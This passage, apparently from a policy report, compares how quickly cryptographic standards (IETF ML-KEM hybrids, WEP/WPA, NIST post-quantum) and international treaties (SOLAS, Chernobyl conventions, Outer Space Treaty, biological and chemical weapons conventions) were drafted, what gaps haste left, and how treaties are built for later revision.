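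Supporters wanted a stable text for organisations whose purchasing rules require ML-KEM alone. Dukhovni (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, stressed that the document would explain how to use ML-KEM alone without recommending it. Lee (2026), in the message that began that exchange, had already argued that there was no good reason to drop the hybrid's second layer, since it adds only 32 bytes and less than a millisecond of computing. Ivezic, a consultant, thinks the group reached a defensible answer but should have shown how it counted.

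Formal analysis settled part of the argument. *Re: FATT Chance* (Sardar, 2026) reports that a model by the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi showed that both versions are secure if their components hold, and that the hybrid stays secure unless both of its components fail at once. Preuß Mattsson objected that an attacker with a quantum computer would already have broken the elliptic curve, so both versions would then depend on ML-KEM. Sardar replied that others dispute whether such a machine would break every elliptic-curve key, but took no side. Much of the disagreement was about how likely ML-KEM is to fail, which no model of TLS can show.

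Sardar also complained that members had to write documents justifying a review even though the triage team was supposed to assess whether one was needed. Kobeissi's results reached the group more than a year after it had adopted the draft. By then, several rounds of argument and appeals had passed, and some companies had implemented the standalone version. An analysis at the start could have narrowed the dispute without adding much to the drafting time.

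### Wi-Fi security and the limits of old hardware

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) included a security method called Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP) in its first Wi-Fi standard in 1997. Researchers had broken WEP by 2001.

WEP used RC4, the same cipher that later caused trouble in TLS. RC4 turns a key into a long stream of random-looking bits, which the sender combines with the message by writing 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. Each stream must be used only once. If the messages 1010 and 0110 are both encrypted with the stream 1001, the results are 0011 and 1111. Combining these gives 1100, the same result as combining the original messages, because the stream cancels out. Anyone who can guess one message can then read the other.

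WEP varied the stream by adding a 24-bit number to the secret key for each packet, which allowed about 16.8 million different streams. If a device picked the numbers at random, it had an even chance of repeating one after about 4,800 packets, or a few seconds of heavy traffic. If it counted upwards, a busy network used them all within hours. In August 2001 Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir described a worse flaw in the way WEP joined the number to the key. It let an eavesdropper recover the secret key, and other researchers soon did so on a real network.

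WEP is a poor example of haste, because the IEEE group had worked on its Wi-Fi standard for about seven years. Most of that effort went into radio and networking. The long drafting did not help with WEP's security, because few of the drafters were trained to assess it and they published without thorough review by outside cryptographers.

An IEEE task group began designing a full replacement, 802.11i. Manufacturers could not leave customers exposed until 802.11i was ready, so the Wi-Fi Alliance, the trade group that certifies products, took parts of an unfinished draft and issued them as an interim fix, Wi-Fi Protected Access (WPA). The first WPA-certified products appeared in April 2003, and the IEEE approved 802.11i in June 2004.

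The network cards already in use largely determined what WPA could contain. Millions of them had RC4 built into their chips and little spare computing power, and owners could change only the software. The designers therefore kept RC4, gave each packet a new key and lengthened the 24-bit number to 48 bits. The old cards could not run a strong check against forged packets, so the designers used a weak one and required the network to shut down for a minute if it detected two forgeries within a minute. An attacker could abuse this rule to keep a network offline.

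802.11i replaced RC4 with the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which often required new hardware. WPA served as a stopgap during that change. Researchers published the first practical attack on WPA's encryption in 2008, and it exposed only short packets. Issuing WPA early probably did more good than waiting another year for the better design, especially as WPA's drafters knew that 802.11i would follow.

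Many organisations did not install either repair promptly. In 2005 thieves broke into the systems of TJX, an American retailer, reportedly through a shop's wireless network that still used WEP, and stole at least 45 million card numbers. The 1997 mistake therefore continued to cause harm after a better standard was available.

802.11i is better than WEP for several reasons besides more careful drafting. Its drafters already knew WEP's mistakes. They could also use AES, which WEP's drafters could not have chosen in 1997 because NIST standardised it only in November 2001. Even so, in 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found that an attacker could replay one message of the 802.11i handshake, making a device reinstall the same key and reset its packet counter. The device then reused its encryption stream, which had also been a weakness of WEP. Researchers had published a correct proof of the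 handshake's security in 2005, but it did not cover the case in which a device installs a key twice.

### Two office document formats

ISO and IEC have a fast track, open to recognised outside organisations, that skips the stages in which a committee normally writes the text. Gutmann notes the claim that this takes a quarter of the usual time. The best-known case is Office Open XML (OOXML), Microsoft's file format for Word, Excel and PowerPoint. A rival format, OpenDocument, had just gone through a similar shortened procedure.

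| | OpenDocument | OOXML |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | File format of OpenOffice | File formats of Microsoft Office |
| Drafting by an industry body | OASIS, December 2002 to May 2005 | Ecma, December 2005 to December 2006 |
| Length | About 700 pages | About 6,000 pages |
| International ballot | Passed in May 2006 with no votes against | Failed in September 2007, passed in spring 2008 |
| Publication by ISO and IEC | November 2006 | November 2008 |

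OASIS approved about 24 pages a month and Ecma about 500. Both groups started from existing software, so these rates don't measure how quickly they developed new technology, but reviewers still had to read every page. National organisations had five months for the OOXML ballot, which meant reading about 40 pages a day.

In the first vote, 17 of the 32 participating members that voted yes or no were in favour (53 per cent), short of the two thirds required. Of all votes cast, 26 per cent were against, just over the 25 per cent allowed. The national organisations sent in about 3,500 comments, many of them duplicates, and Ecma answered them with 1,027 proposed changes and explanations.

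Delegates met in Geneva for five days in February 2008 to settle these responses. At eight hours a day, they had about 2 minutes and 20 seconds for each. They discussed a minority individually and voted on most of the rest in a single paper ballot, in which many delegations abstained or took no position. Several countries then changed their votes. OOXML passed with 75 per cent of participating members in favour and 14 per cent of all votes against. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, but ISO and IEC rejected their appeals.

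Microsoft argued that billions of existing documents needed a format that preserved all their features, and that OpenDocument could not do this. It said that the text was long because it was complete, that the comments had improved it, and that IBM had organised much of the opposition to protect a rival product. It also argued that governments, which had asked for open formats, should be able to choose between two.

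Critics replied that a second standard for the same purpose mainly protected Microsoft's market. They also found instructions that a competitor could not follow, such as one to space text like Word 95, with no explanation of how. The text also included Excel's treatment of 1900 as a leap year, a mistake copied from an older spreadsheet program. Microsoft replied that correcting it would shift dates in existing files. Critics also accused the company of filling national committees with its business partners. In Sweden, a Microsoft employee had offered partners marketing support if they joined the committee and voted in favour. Microsoft said that the offer was one person's error and had been withdrawn. The Swedish organisation cancelled its vote because one participant had voted more than once.

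The Geneva meeting split OOXML into two forms, a "strict" form that leaves out much of the old behaviour and a "transitional" form that keeps it for existing documents. Microsoft Office 2010 could read strict files but not write them. Later versions could write them but still saved in the transitional form by default. Although the committee had corrected much of the text, existing users continued to use the form closest to the version that had failed.

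OpenDocument was approved more easily partly because it was less complete. Reviewers can finish 700 pages more easily than 6,000, but omissions are also harder for them to notice than errors. The first version of OpenDocument did not define spreadsheet formulas, so two programs could both follow the standard and calculate different results from the same file. OASIS added a definition in 2011.

OOXML also faced opponents with money at stake. A slower procedure would not have removed them, and the bargaining models suggest it might have prolonged the dispute. The fast track's clearest fault was that it gave OOXML's 6,000 pages the same five months as a short text.

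### NIST's open competition

NIST took nearly eight years to produce cryptographic standards that could withstand quantum computers. It asked for designs in December 2016, accepted 69 as complete, and invited cryptographers around the world to attack them. It narrowed the candidates in 2019 and 2020, announced its first choices in July 2022, and published three standards in August 2024. ML-KEM is used to agree on encryption keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are used for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message.

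Researchers broke two designs late in NIST's competition. Rainbow, a signature method first published in 2005, was one of three signature finalists when Ward Beullens broke its smallest version in February 2022. Recovering a secret key took a weekend on a laptop. SIKE, a method for agreeing on keys, had just entered a fourth round of study that July when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in about an hour on a single processor core. If NIST had ended the competition in 2020, it might have made Rainbow a standard. NIST was more cautious about SIKE, then only a reserve candidate.

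These failures support the case for long public review, but they also weaken any claim that surviving such a review proves a design safe. Rainbow had been public for about 17 years and the idea behind SIKE for 11. Castryck and Decru relied on a theorem from 1997, so the mathematics they needed had been available throughout.

Waiting was also risky, because a spy can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once a powerful enough quantum computer exists. Information recorded in 2020 that must stay secret for 15 years is at risk if such a machine arrives before 2035. Hybrids reduced the danger of acting early. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on real web connections, but always combined it with an elliptic-curve key exchange. When SIKE was broken three years later, anyone who had recorded those connections still had to break the elliptic-curve exchange to read them.

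NIST also moved faster on two signature methods, LMS and XMSS, which it approved outside the competition in October 2020. The IETF's research arm had already published specifications for both, and their security rests on hash functions, which cryptographers understand well. Their drawback was also known. A signer must never use the same one-time key twice, so the methods suit occasional tasks such as signing software updates better than everyday web traffic. NIST's example shows that one standards body can work at different speeds on different parts of a problem, depending on how much is already settled.

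Uncertainty continued after the standards were published. On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released four papers on lattice problems, with results found by an internal version of its Claude model. One gives a quantum algorithm for certain problems related to ML-KEM and ML-DSA, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *KI und Kryptografie*. As the structure becomes larger, the algorithm's running time grows far more slowly than an exponential search's. At the sizes in use, however, it would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe, according to Martin (2026) in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. The other three papers support the security of lattice methods, and 21 cryptography specialists agreed that neither standard is broken.

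An elliptic curve would offer little protection if someone improved this attack, because the attacker would need a quantum computer and could use it on the curve too. A second method based on different mathematics would help more. NIST has kept working on such alternatives. Its *Post-Quantum Cryptography* lists a March 2025 report on the fourth round, in which NIST chose HQC, a method based on error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM. A further round for signatures was still under way in May 2026.

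Replacing the old methods will take longer than choosing new ones. In March, Regenscheid (2026) presented NIST's draft plan to discourage the vulnerable methods after 2030 and forbid them after 2035. *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) describes the final version, which came out in October and keeps the 2030 date for RSA and elliptic curves of every approved size. The IETF's *Post-Quantum Authentication* reports that engineers are already deploying the new methods for agreeing on keys but have made much less progress with those for proving identity.

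## Treaties concluded quickly, and what they left out

Governments have concluded some treaties on dangerous technologies within months. The table compares four fairly quick ones with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took far longer. The drafting times are approximate and exclude ratification.

| Treaty | Trigger | Time to agreed text | Main gap | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship safety (1914) | Sinking of the Titanic, 1912 | 2 months | Few ratifications, patchy enforcement | New convention in 1929 |
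| Outer space (1967) | Approaching Moon landings | 6 months | Details of rescue, compensation and registration | Agreements opened in 1968, 1972 and 1975 |
| Biological weapons (1972) | British proposal and American renunciation, 1969 | 26 months | No inspections | Protocol talks collapsed in 2001, new talks under way in 2026 |
| Nuclear accidents (two conventions, 1986) | Chernobyl, 1986 | 4 months | Reactor safety, weapons accidents | Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994 |
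| Chemical weapons (1993) | Chemical warfare in the 1980s, end of the Cold War | 12 years | No sure way to find undeclared weapons | Additions to the list of controlled chemicals in 2019 |

### Ship safety after the Titanic

The Titanic had lifeboat places for only about half of the people on board when it sank in April 1912. Delegates from 13 countries met in London in November 1913, divided the work among six committees and signed a convention on 20 January 1914. According to the National Archives' *The Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS)*, the 73-article convention required ships to carry lifeboats and lifejackets for everyone, hold drills and pass yearly inspections. The larger classes of ship had to keep a continuous radio watch, and an international patrol would warn of icebergs.

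The First World War began before any state had ratified the convention. Only five of the 13 governments ratified it, all in the last two days of December 1914, and Britain reserved the right to put off enforcing parts of it until the war ended. According to the Lyttelton Times' *Safety at Sea* (1914), the US Senate approved the convention only on condition that the United States could set higher standards for American and foreign ships.

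UK Parliament's *Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea*, a treaty record, gives 1 July 1915 as the date the convention came into force. But the New Zealand Herald's *Safety of Life at Sea* (1927) reported that no state had applied it completely, though some had put parts of it into their own laws. Both accounts can be true if the convention was legally in force among the few states that had ratified it and they enforced only some of its rules.

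By then the text was also out of date. Sinkings during the war had shown the value of rafts that a crew could throw overboard quickly, and radio equipment had improved. In 1927 Britain sent the other signatories detailed proposals for a revision. Delegates from 18 countries then met in London and agreed on a new convention in only six weeks, finishing on 31 May 1929. Marine Review (1929) reported that the delegates kept the 1914 principles for dividing hulls into watertight compartments and expected the new rules to apply from July 1931. New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea with Annexed Regulations* dates the rules' entry into force to 1 January 1933, three months after eight governments ratified on a single day.

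More than 20 years passed between the sinking of the Titanic and a widely applied treaty, but the two conferences took up only about three and a half months of that time. The First World War caused much of the remaining delay, so the 1914 convention is weak evidence that quick drafting produces bad rules. Governments replaced the text again in 1948, 1960 and 1974. The 1974 version made later changes easier through tacit acceptance, under which an amendment takes effect unless enough states object.

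### Nuclear accidents after Chernobyl

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 spread radioactive material across Europe, and the Soviet government did not disclose the accident for nearly three days. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) soon called in government experts to draft two conventions, one on early notification of accidents and one on emergency assistance. Experts from 62 countries drafted both within five weeks, according to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* (1987). The agency's members adopted them on 26 September, and the notification convention took effect a month later.

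The experts had earlier work to build on. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006) recounts that the IAEA had worked on a multilateral assistance agreement in the mid-1960s but concluded it was unattainable. After the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States asked the IAEA to prepare a convention. Its members thought negotiating one would take too long, so they wrote voluntary guidelines first. The IAEA issued these in 1984 and 1985, and the conventions largely made them binding.

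International negotiations produced only guidelines in the seven years after Three Mile Island, but two treaties on the same subject in the four months after Chernobyl. Experts had learned fairly little in between about how to report an accident, but governments had become much more willing to accept a duty to report one, probably because Chernobyl's fallout had crossed so many borders.

The quick drafting still left gaps. The notification duty applies only if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for safety in another state. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) reported that the Netherlands had called on states to report any accident that led to an emergency response outside the plant. The conference referred this and other proposals to the IAEA's board for later discussion. The duty also excluded accidents with nuclear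 weapons, although the five declared nuclear powers promised to disclose any that seemed likely to affect a neighbour. The IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, called the result "the common denominator that was achievable today".

The narrower duty might have made little difference at Chernobyl. The head of the Soviet delegation said the authorities disclosed the accident slowly because they did not realise its scale or expect contamination to leave the country. If so, they could have delayed just as long under the new convention. The Dutch threshold would have been harder to overlook, since the authorities evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat on 27 April, the day before they told the world.

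Neither convention covered how to build or run a reactor safely. People had suggested a treaty on that since the 1960s, but most governments preferred recommendations. A power station stays in one country, unlike a ship or an aircraft, so its safety had seemed a national matter. The IAEA began preparing a treaty only in late 1991. *New Convention on Nuclear Safety* notes that the fall of communism had by then drawn attention to ageing reactors in the former Soviet bloc. The drafting took less than two years, with the first meeting in May 1992 and the last in early February 1994, according to Jankowitsch and Flakus in *International convention on nuclear safety* (1994). States adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety that June, eight years after Chernobyl.

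The later start did not lead to a strict treaty. The drafting group limited it to civil power plants on land and left radioactive waste to another convention, which followed in 1997. According to its preamble, the *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) commits members to fundamental principles rather than "detailed safety standards". Members report to each other about every three years and face no penalties for falling short. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, Switzerland proposed applying the standards for new plants to old ones as well. In World Nuclear News' *Regulators decide against convention change*, the head of the Swiss regulator says too many countries would have been unable to ratify the change.

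Three IAEA lawyers judge the convention more favourably. In the joint report, they call early pessimism about the reviews unfounded and cite growing participation and openness. They note that the 2005 review found every attending country in compliance. That result is hard to interpret because the convention sets general principles, which are easier to satisfy than technical limits.

### Outer space

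The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Outer Space Treaty without a disaster to prompt them, because both were preparing to land on the Moon and neither wanted the other to claim it or to station nuclear weapons in orbit. They submitted drafts in June 1966, and the UN General Assembly endorsed a common text that December. States began signing the treaty on 27 January 1967, and it came into force that October.

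Most of the principles in the 1967 Outer Space Treaty were already in a non-binding declaration that the UN General Assembly had adopted unanimously in 1963. The declaration said that no country could claim territory in space and that governments were responsible for their citizens' activities there. The General Assembly had also called on states not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. The treaty made these commitments binding and reserved the Moon for peaceful purposes.

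The 1967 Outer Space Treaty left many practical questions open. It required states to help astronauts in distress and pay for damage caused by their space objects, but set out no procedure for claiming compensation. It did not define where space begins or ban conventional weapons in orbit. Diplomats had been discussing rescue and liability separately since 1962, so they knew they were deferring the details. They agreed on rescue within a year of the treaty. Agreement on liability took until 1971, partly because governments disagreed about limits on compensation and whether a tribunal's award should bind them. The final liability convention makes an award binding only if both sides agree. A convention requiring states to register their space objects opened for signature in 1975.

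Canada soon needed the liability rules, when a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite broke up over the north of the country in January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million in 1981. States adopted the Moon Agreement in 1979 to fill another gap, the use of the Moon's resources, but the attempt largely failed, as neither superpower joined. A short treaty of principles can therefore help later negotiators where states' interests are compatible, but it does not guarantee that they will fill the gaps it leaves.

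### Biological and chemical weapons

Until 1969, disarmament negotiators in Geneva discussed chemical and biological weapons together. Britain then proposed starting with biological weapons, and that July it submitted a draft treaty. In November President Nixon renounced American biological weapons unconditionally. The Soviet Union wanted to keep the two subjects together until 1971. On 5 August that year, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts, and the negotiators finished on 28 September, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975.

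The Biological Weapons Convention's definition of what it bans has lasted well because it covers any biological agent or toxin, in any quantity, that has no peaceful justification. It therefore applies to pathogens that nobody had discovered or engineered in 1972. But the convention set up no inspectorate. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused government may have a veto.

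The Soviet Union was one of the states with a veto, and it greatly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992. Tucker argues in *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Compliance Protocol* that the convention could not prevent such violations because it had no enforcement mechanism.

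The Chemical Weapons Convention took much longer to negotiate. A working group in Geneva began defining the elements of a treaty in 1980, its successor received a full negotiating mandate in 1984, and negotiators completed the text in September 1992. Under the convention, states declare their stockpiles and relevant factories, and international inspectors check both. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site. From the late 1980s, governments tried out draft inspection procedures at their own chemical plants, which let them find problems before the rules became binding.

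Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention had verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles by July 2023, but they were less successful against concealment. Syria's forces continued to use chemical weapons after the country joined the convention in 2013. No government demanded a short-notice inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

### Would more time have produced inspections?

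The quickly concluded biological weapons treaty has no inspections, while the slower weapons treaty has detailed rules for them. Haste does not explain the difference, because the biological negotiators had time to consider the problem. Britain's 1969 draft already included a procedure for complaints and investigations, according to NTI, an American security organisation. Pandora Report's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (2025) says that non-aligned states wanted stringent verification. Britain and the United States gave up the investigation procedure to get Soviet agreement.

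The two superpowers had different reasons to accept a weak text. According to Pandora Report, the Soviet Union did not intend to comply. The United States had already given up its biological weapons, so any treaty was a gain if it led others to do the same. In a *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Kissinger told Nixon that an agreement would bind other countries to a position the United States had "already adopted unilaterally".

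Later negotiations lasted three times as long as those on the original convention and still failed. In 1994 the convention's members set up a group to draft a legally binding instrument, with a mandate that expressly included possible verification measures (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). The group met for about six and a half years, from January 1995 until the summer of 2001, when the United States rejected the draft protocol and the talks collapsed.

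American officials said inspections would not work for biological weapons. A fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and a laboratory can destroy a small culture before inspectors arrive and regrow it later. Chemical arsenals were easier to find and count because the largest contained tens of thousands of tonnes. The U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* records that Nixon also ordered a review of the American position on chemical weapons talks, focused on verification.

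It is hard to separate doubts about whether inspections would work from reluctance to accept them. The United States also wanted to protect its biodefence work and its companies' trade secrets, so even a workable system would have had drawbacks for it. Klotz (2019) criticises the Bush and Obama administrations for rejecting the protocol on the grounds that it could not verify compliance, when in his view its main aim was transparency. If he is right, technical doubts do not fully explain the American refusal, since visits and declarations can be informative without proving that a country has no weapons.

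In the chemical weapons talks, too, governments' willingness to agree seems to have mattered more than drafting time. The talks made limited progress on inspections until 1987, when the Soviet Union accepted mandatory short-notice inspections. The long negotiation helped by keeping diplomats and technical experts at work until governments changed their minds. It also had a drawback, since Iraq used chemical weapons extensively in the 1980s while the talks continued. An earlier treaty might not have stopped Iraq, because it had already joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war.

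Haste did have one drawback. By settling biological weapons separately in 1971, governments gave up the chance to bargain over biological and chemical weapons together when the Soviet Union became more open to inspections. They might have agreed a joint treaty in 1992. But the technical difficulties would have remained, Russia still had a biological programme to hide, and the world would have gone 20 more years without a ban on possessing biological weapons.

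In 2026, governments were still discussing how to begin work on compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). Their working group, created in 2022, has to reach consensus on measures to strengthen the convention. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026), a report by the observer Richard Guthrie, describes agreement that a review conference in 2027 should set up a further group on compliance and verification. Delegates disagreed about that group's remit. The United States wanted verification to focus on the ban on developing and possessing biological weapons and the duty to destroy existing ones, while many others wanted it to cover more of the convention. Delegates also disagreed about whether to refer to "legally-binding" measures.

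By the end of August, delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of the draft report formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). This figure can mislead because no state has to honour its agreement to individual paragraphs unless the whole text passes, and some of the most disputed passages remain. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference, warned that the process could collapse without a deal. The last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA.

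These talks have stretched over years but included little working time. According to CBW Events (2026), they were allotted 60 days of substantive discussion over four years, or 12 five-day weeks. The 1913–14 ship safety conference met for about two months, and the experts who met after Chernobyl drafted two conventions in five weeks. The length of a negotiation in years therefore partly reflects how often diplomats meet. More meeting days would help negotiators finish the wording, but probably wouldn't win over a government that objects to the outcome.

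### What quick treaties have in common

Quick negotiations nearly always began with an existing text. The space negotiators had the 1963 declaration, the Chernobyl experts had the IAEA guidelines, the biological negotiators had the British draft, and the 1929 delegates had the 1914 convention to revise. The 1914 convention was only a partial exception, because its drafters could draw on national shipping laws and the findings of the Titanic inquiries.

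Having a draft ready shortens the drafting, but it does not create agreement. The IAEA had a draft assistance agreement in the 1960s and abandoned it. For AI, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) so that governments would have a text ready for "rapid adoption". They acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist and that advances in AI could make their proposal less effective. A draft kept in reserve therefore needs regular updating, particularly if it relies on technical thresholds.

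The quick treaties also required little of governments. Reporting an accident costs far less than rebuilding a reactor. In 1967 nuclear weapons in orbit offered few advantages over missiles on the ground, and by 1971 the United States had no biological weapons programme to give up. The ship safety rules of 1914 were more expensive, but shipowners paid most of the cost. Even so, by 1927 shipowners' voluntary improvements had exceeded the convention's requirements, according to the New Zealand Herald. The newspaper argued that a treaty was still needed to cover less conscientious owners.

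Negotiators often make a treaty easier to agree on by leaving out the most contentious parts, so not every gap is caused by speed. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident was concluded quickly partly because it did not cover reactor design, and the Biological Weapons Convention partly because it had no inspections. If negotiators had insisted on including these, they would probably have taken longer or failed. With another year but no change in governments' interests, they might have improved the wording without filling the gaps.

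Narrow scope explains the speed less reliably. The 1986 conventions were narrow, but the 1914 convention covered everything from hull design to distress signals. The Outer Space Treaty was also broad, and its drafters saved time by stating principles without much detail. Its rule on weapons in orbit and the separate ban on biological weapons were ambitious, but neither gave inspectors routine access to national facilities. Negotiators can agree quickly on a broad subject if they settle for general duties, or if, like the ship safety experts, they already know a good deal about how to meet specific ones.

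### The negotiations that left no treaty

All of these comparisons use completed treaties, which makes quick negotiation look more successful than it is. A quick attempt that fails may leave only minutes, without the signatures, official record and historians that a completed treaty has. The IAEA's attempt at an assistance agreement in the 1960s, for example, gets half a sentence and a footnote in the agency's joint report on nuclear law. If most failed attempts are this obscure, nobody can say what share of quick negotiations succeed, or whether a prior draft and low costs were just as common among the failures.

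Starting from disasters gives a better test of whether a shock speeds up agreement, because it includes cases where no treaty followed. The list below covers only a few famous disasters.

| Disaster | New global treaty text within two years? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Titanic, 1912 | Yes | Convention signed after 21 months |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No | Voluntary guidelines in 1984 and 1985 |
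| Bhopal chemical leak, 1984 | No | Labour convention on industrial accidents in 1993 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Two conventions adopted after five months |
| Fukushima, 2011 | No | Action plan centred on existing treaties |
| Covid-19, from 2020 | No | Pandemic Agreement adopted in 2025, with an annex unfinished |

Only two of the six led to a new global treaty text within two years. When the Fukushima accident happened, governments already had the treaties written since Chernobyl, and an IAEA account describes the main emphasis afterwards as putting these into effect. That may have been sensible, so the lack of a new treaty is not always a failure. The pandemic killed far more people than Chernobyl but raised questions with more money at stake, including how countries should share pathogens and the vaccines that companies develop from them. WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on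 pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026) shows that governments were still negotiating the rules on sharing in September 2026, more than a year after adopting the main agreement.

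## Treaties designed to be revised

Governments can reduce the harm from a gap in a treaty by agreeing in advance how to fill it. They have done this in treaties on telegraphs, radio, aircraft, ships and industrial chemicals. The procedures differ mainly in how many governments must act before a change becomes binding, and in what a government can do if it disagrees.

| Device | Example | Who adopts a change | When it binds | Options for a government that disagrees |
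|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision conference | Radio Regulations | Conference of all member states | Usually about a year later | Refuse consent or enter a reservation |
| Technical annex | Aviation standards | Two thirds of an elected council | At least three months later, unless most members disapprove | Declare a difference |
| Tacit acceptance | Ship safety rules | Two thirds of the parties voting | At least 18 months later | Object and stay outside the change |
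| Adjustment | Limits on ozone-depleting chemicals | The parties, by a special majority if necessary | Six months after formal notice | Leave the treaty |
| Ordinary amendment | New chemicals, changes to a treaty's main articles | The parties, followed by ratification | From 19 months to 14 years in the cases below | Decline to ratify |

### Revision conferences

In the early 1850s, clerks at many European borders wrote out each telegram by hand and passed it to colleagues on the other side, because the national lines did not connect. Regional agreements had closed some of the gaps between the national lines by 1 March 1865, when delegates from 20 states met in Paris. The International Telegraph Convention, which they signed on 17 May, set common rules for equipment and charges and committed members to regular conferences to revise the text, starting in Vienna in 1868.

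At the 1875 conference in St Petersburg, governments divided the telegraph rules into two parts. A short convention stated the principles, and only diplomats could change it. Separate regulations covered charges and procedures, and telegraph officials could revise them at later conferences. Governments left the convention unchanged until they replaced it in 1932, while officials revised the regulations eight times.

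Radio followed the same pattern. In the early 1900s the Marconi company generally told its operators not to exchange messages with ships that used rival equipment. The Berlin radio convention of 1906 required coastal stations to communicate with any ship, but some governments, including Britain's, rejected the same duty between ships, so the delegates put it in an optional agreement. The next conference opened in London in June 1912, less than two months after the Titanic sank, and made the duty between ships compulsory. Governments could respond to the disaster quickly because the conference was already scheduled.

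The ITU's members now revise the Radio Regulations, which divide radio frequencies among different uses, at a conference every three to four years. Each conference proposes the agenda for the next one. Engineers then spend several years studying whether the proposed services would interfere with each other, and governments negotiate the changes in about four weeks. Most of the changes from the conference that ended in December 2023 came into force on 1 January 2025. A government that says nothing for 36 months after that date counts as having consented.

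The long cycle can be too slow for companies. In 2015 the conference listed the high-frequency bands that engineers should study for 5G mobile networks and put off the decision until 2019. The list left out the 28 GHz band, which the United States and South Korea favoured. American operators were selling services in that band before the 2019 conference met.

### Technical annexes

The Chicago Convention on civil aviation was negotiated in just over five weeks. Delegates met on 1 November 1944, and 52 states signed the text on 7 December. That was too little time to write detailed rules for aircraft, pilots and airports, so the delegates gave the job to a new body, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), whose members elect the governments that sit on its Council. They also left ICAO draft technical annexes to start from.

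ICAO's Council adopts or amends an annex by a two-thirds vote. The change takes effect after three months, or longer if the Council decides, unless a majority of all member states register disapproval. A government that cannot or will not follow a new standard must tell ICAO within 60 days how its rules will differ, and ICAO informs the other governments so that pilots and airlines know where practice varies. No differences are allowed over the high seas.

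This right to differ made it easier for governments to let a council legislate for them, but it could have left the standards with little force. Aviation partly solves this problem because governments need only recognise each other's certificates for aircraft and crews if the certificates meet the minimum standards, so a country that falls short risks having its aircraft turned away. But governments do not always report their differences, and ICAO has run audits since the 1990s partly to find unreported ones.

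Changing the convention itself is much slower. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, ICAO's members took eight months to agree on an article against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight. The article needed ratification by about two thirds of the members and came into force in October 1998, more than 14 years after its adoption.

The 1944 Chicago conference also postponed the commercial question of who could fly passengers between which countries. The United States, which had most of the world's transport aircraft, wanted open competition. Britain wanted an international authority to share out routes and capacity. A separate agreement on these rights attracted few members, and governments negotiated in pairs instead, beginning with an Anglo-American deal in 1946. More than 80 years after the conference, they still have no general treaty on the subject.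 ICAO's experts later solved the technical problem that the delegates had deferred, but the dispute over routes continued because the countries' interests still conflicted.

### Tacit acceptance

Governments first tried to update ship safety rules by ordinary amendment. The 1960 ship safety convention, a successor to the hurried text of 1914, was the first major task of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. Its drafters intended to keep it up to date through periodic amendments, according to Oceans Atlas' *SOLAS Convention*. An amendment needed acceptance by two thirds of the parties. IMO's *Conventions* records that governments adopted amendments in six years between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to come into force.

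In 1974 they wrote a new convention that included all these amendments and reversed the meaning of silence. The amending article, reproduced in i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, works as follows for most of the technical rules:

1. A government proposes a change, and IMO circulates it at least six months before the discussion.
2. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopts it by two thirds of the parties present and voting. At least a third of all parties must be there.
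3. The parties have two years to object. The committee can set a different period, but never less than one year.
4. The change fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of world tonnage.
5. Otherwise it comes into force six months later for everyone except the objectors. Any other government can give itself up to a year's extra time.

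At least 18 months must therefore pass between adoption and entry into force, and IMO says 18 to 24 months is usual. Governments adopted security rules in December 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the rules applied from July 2004.

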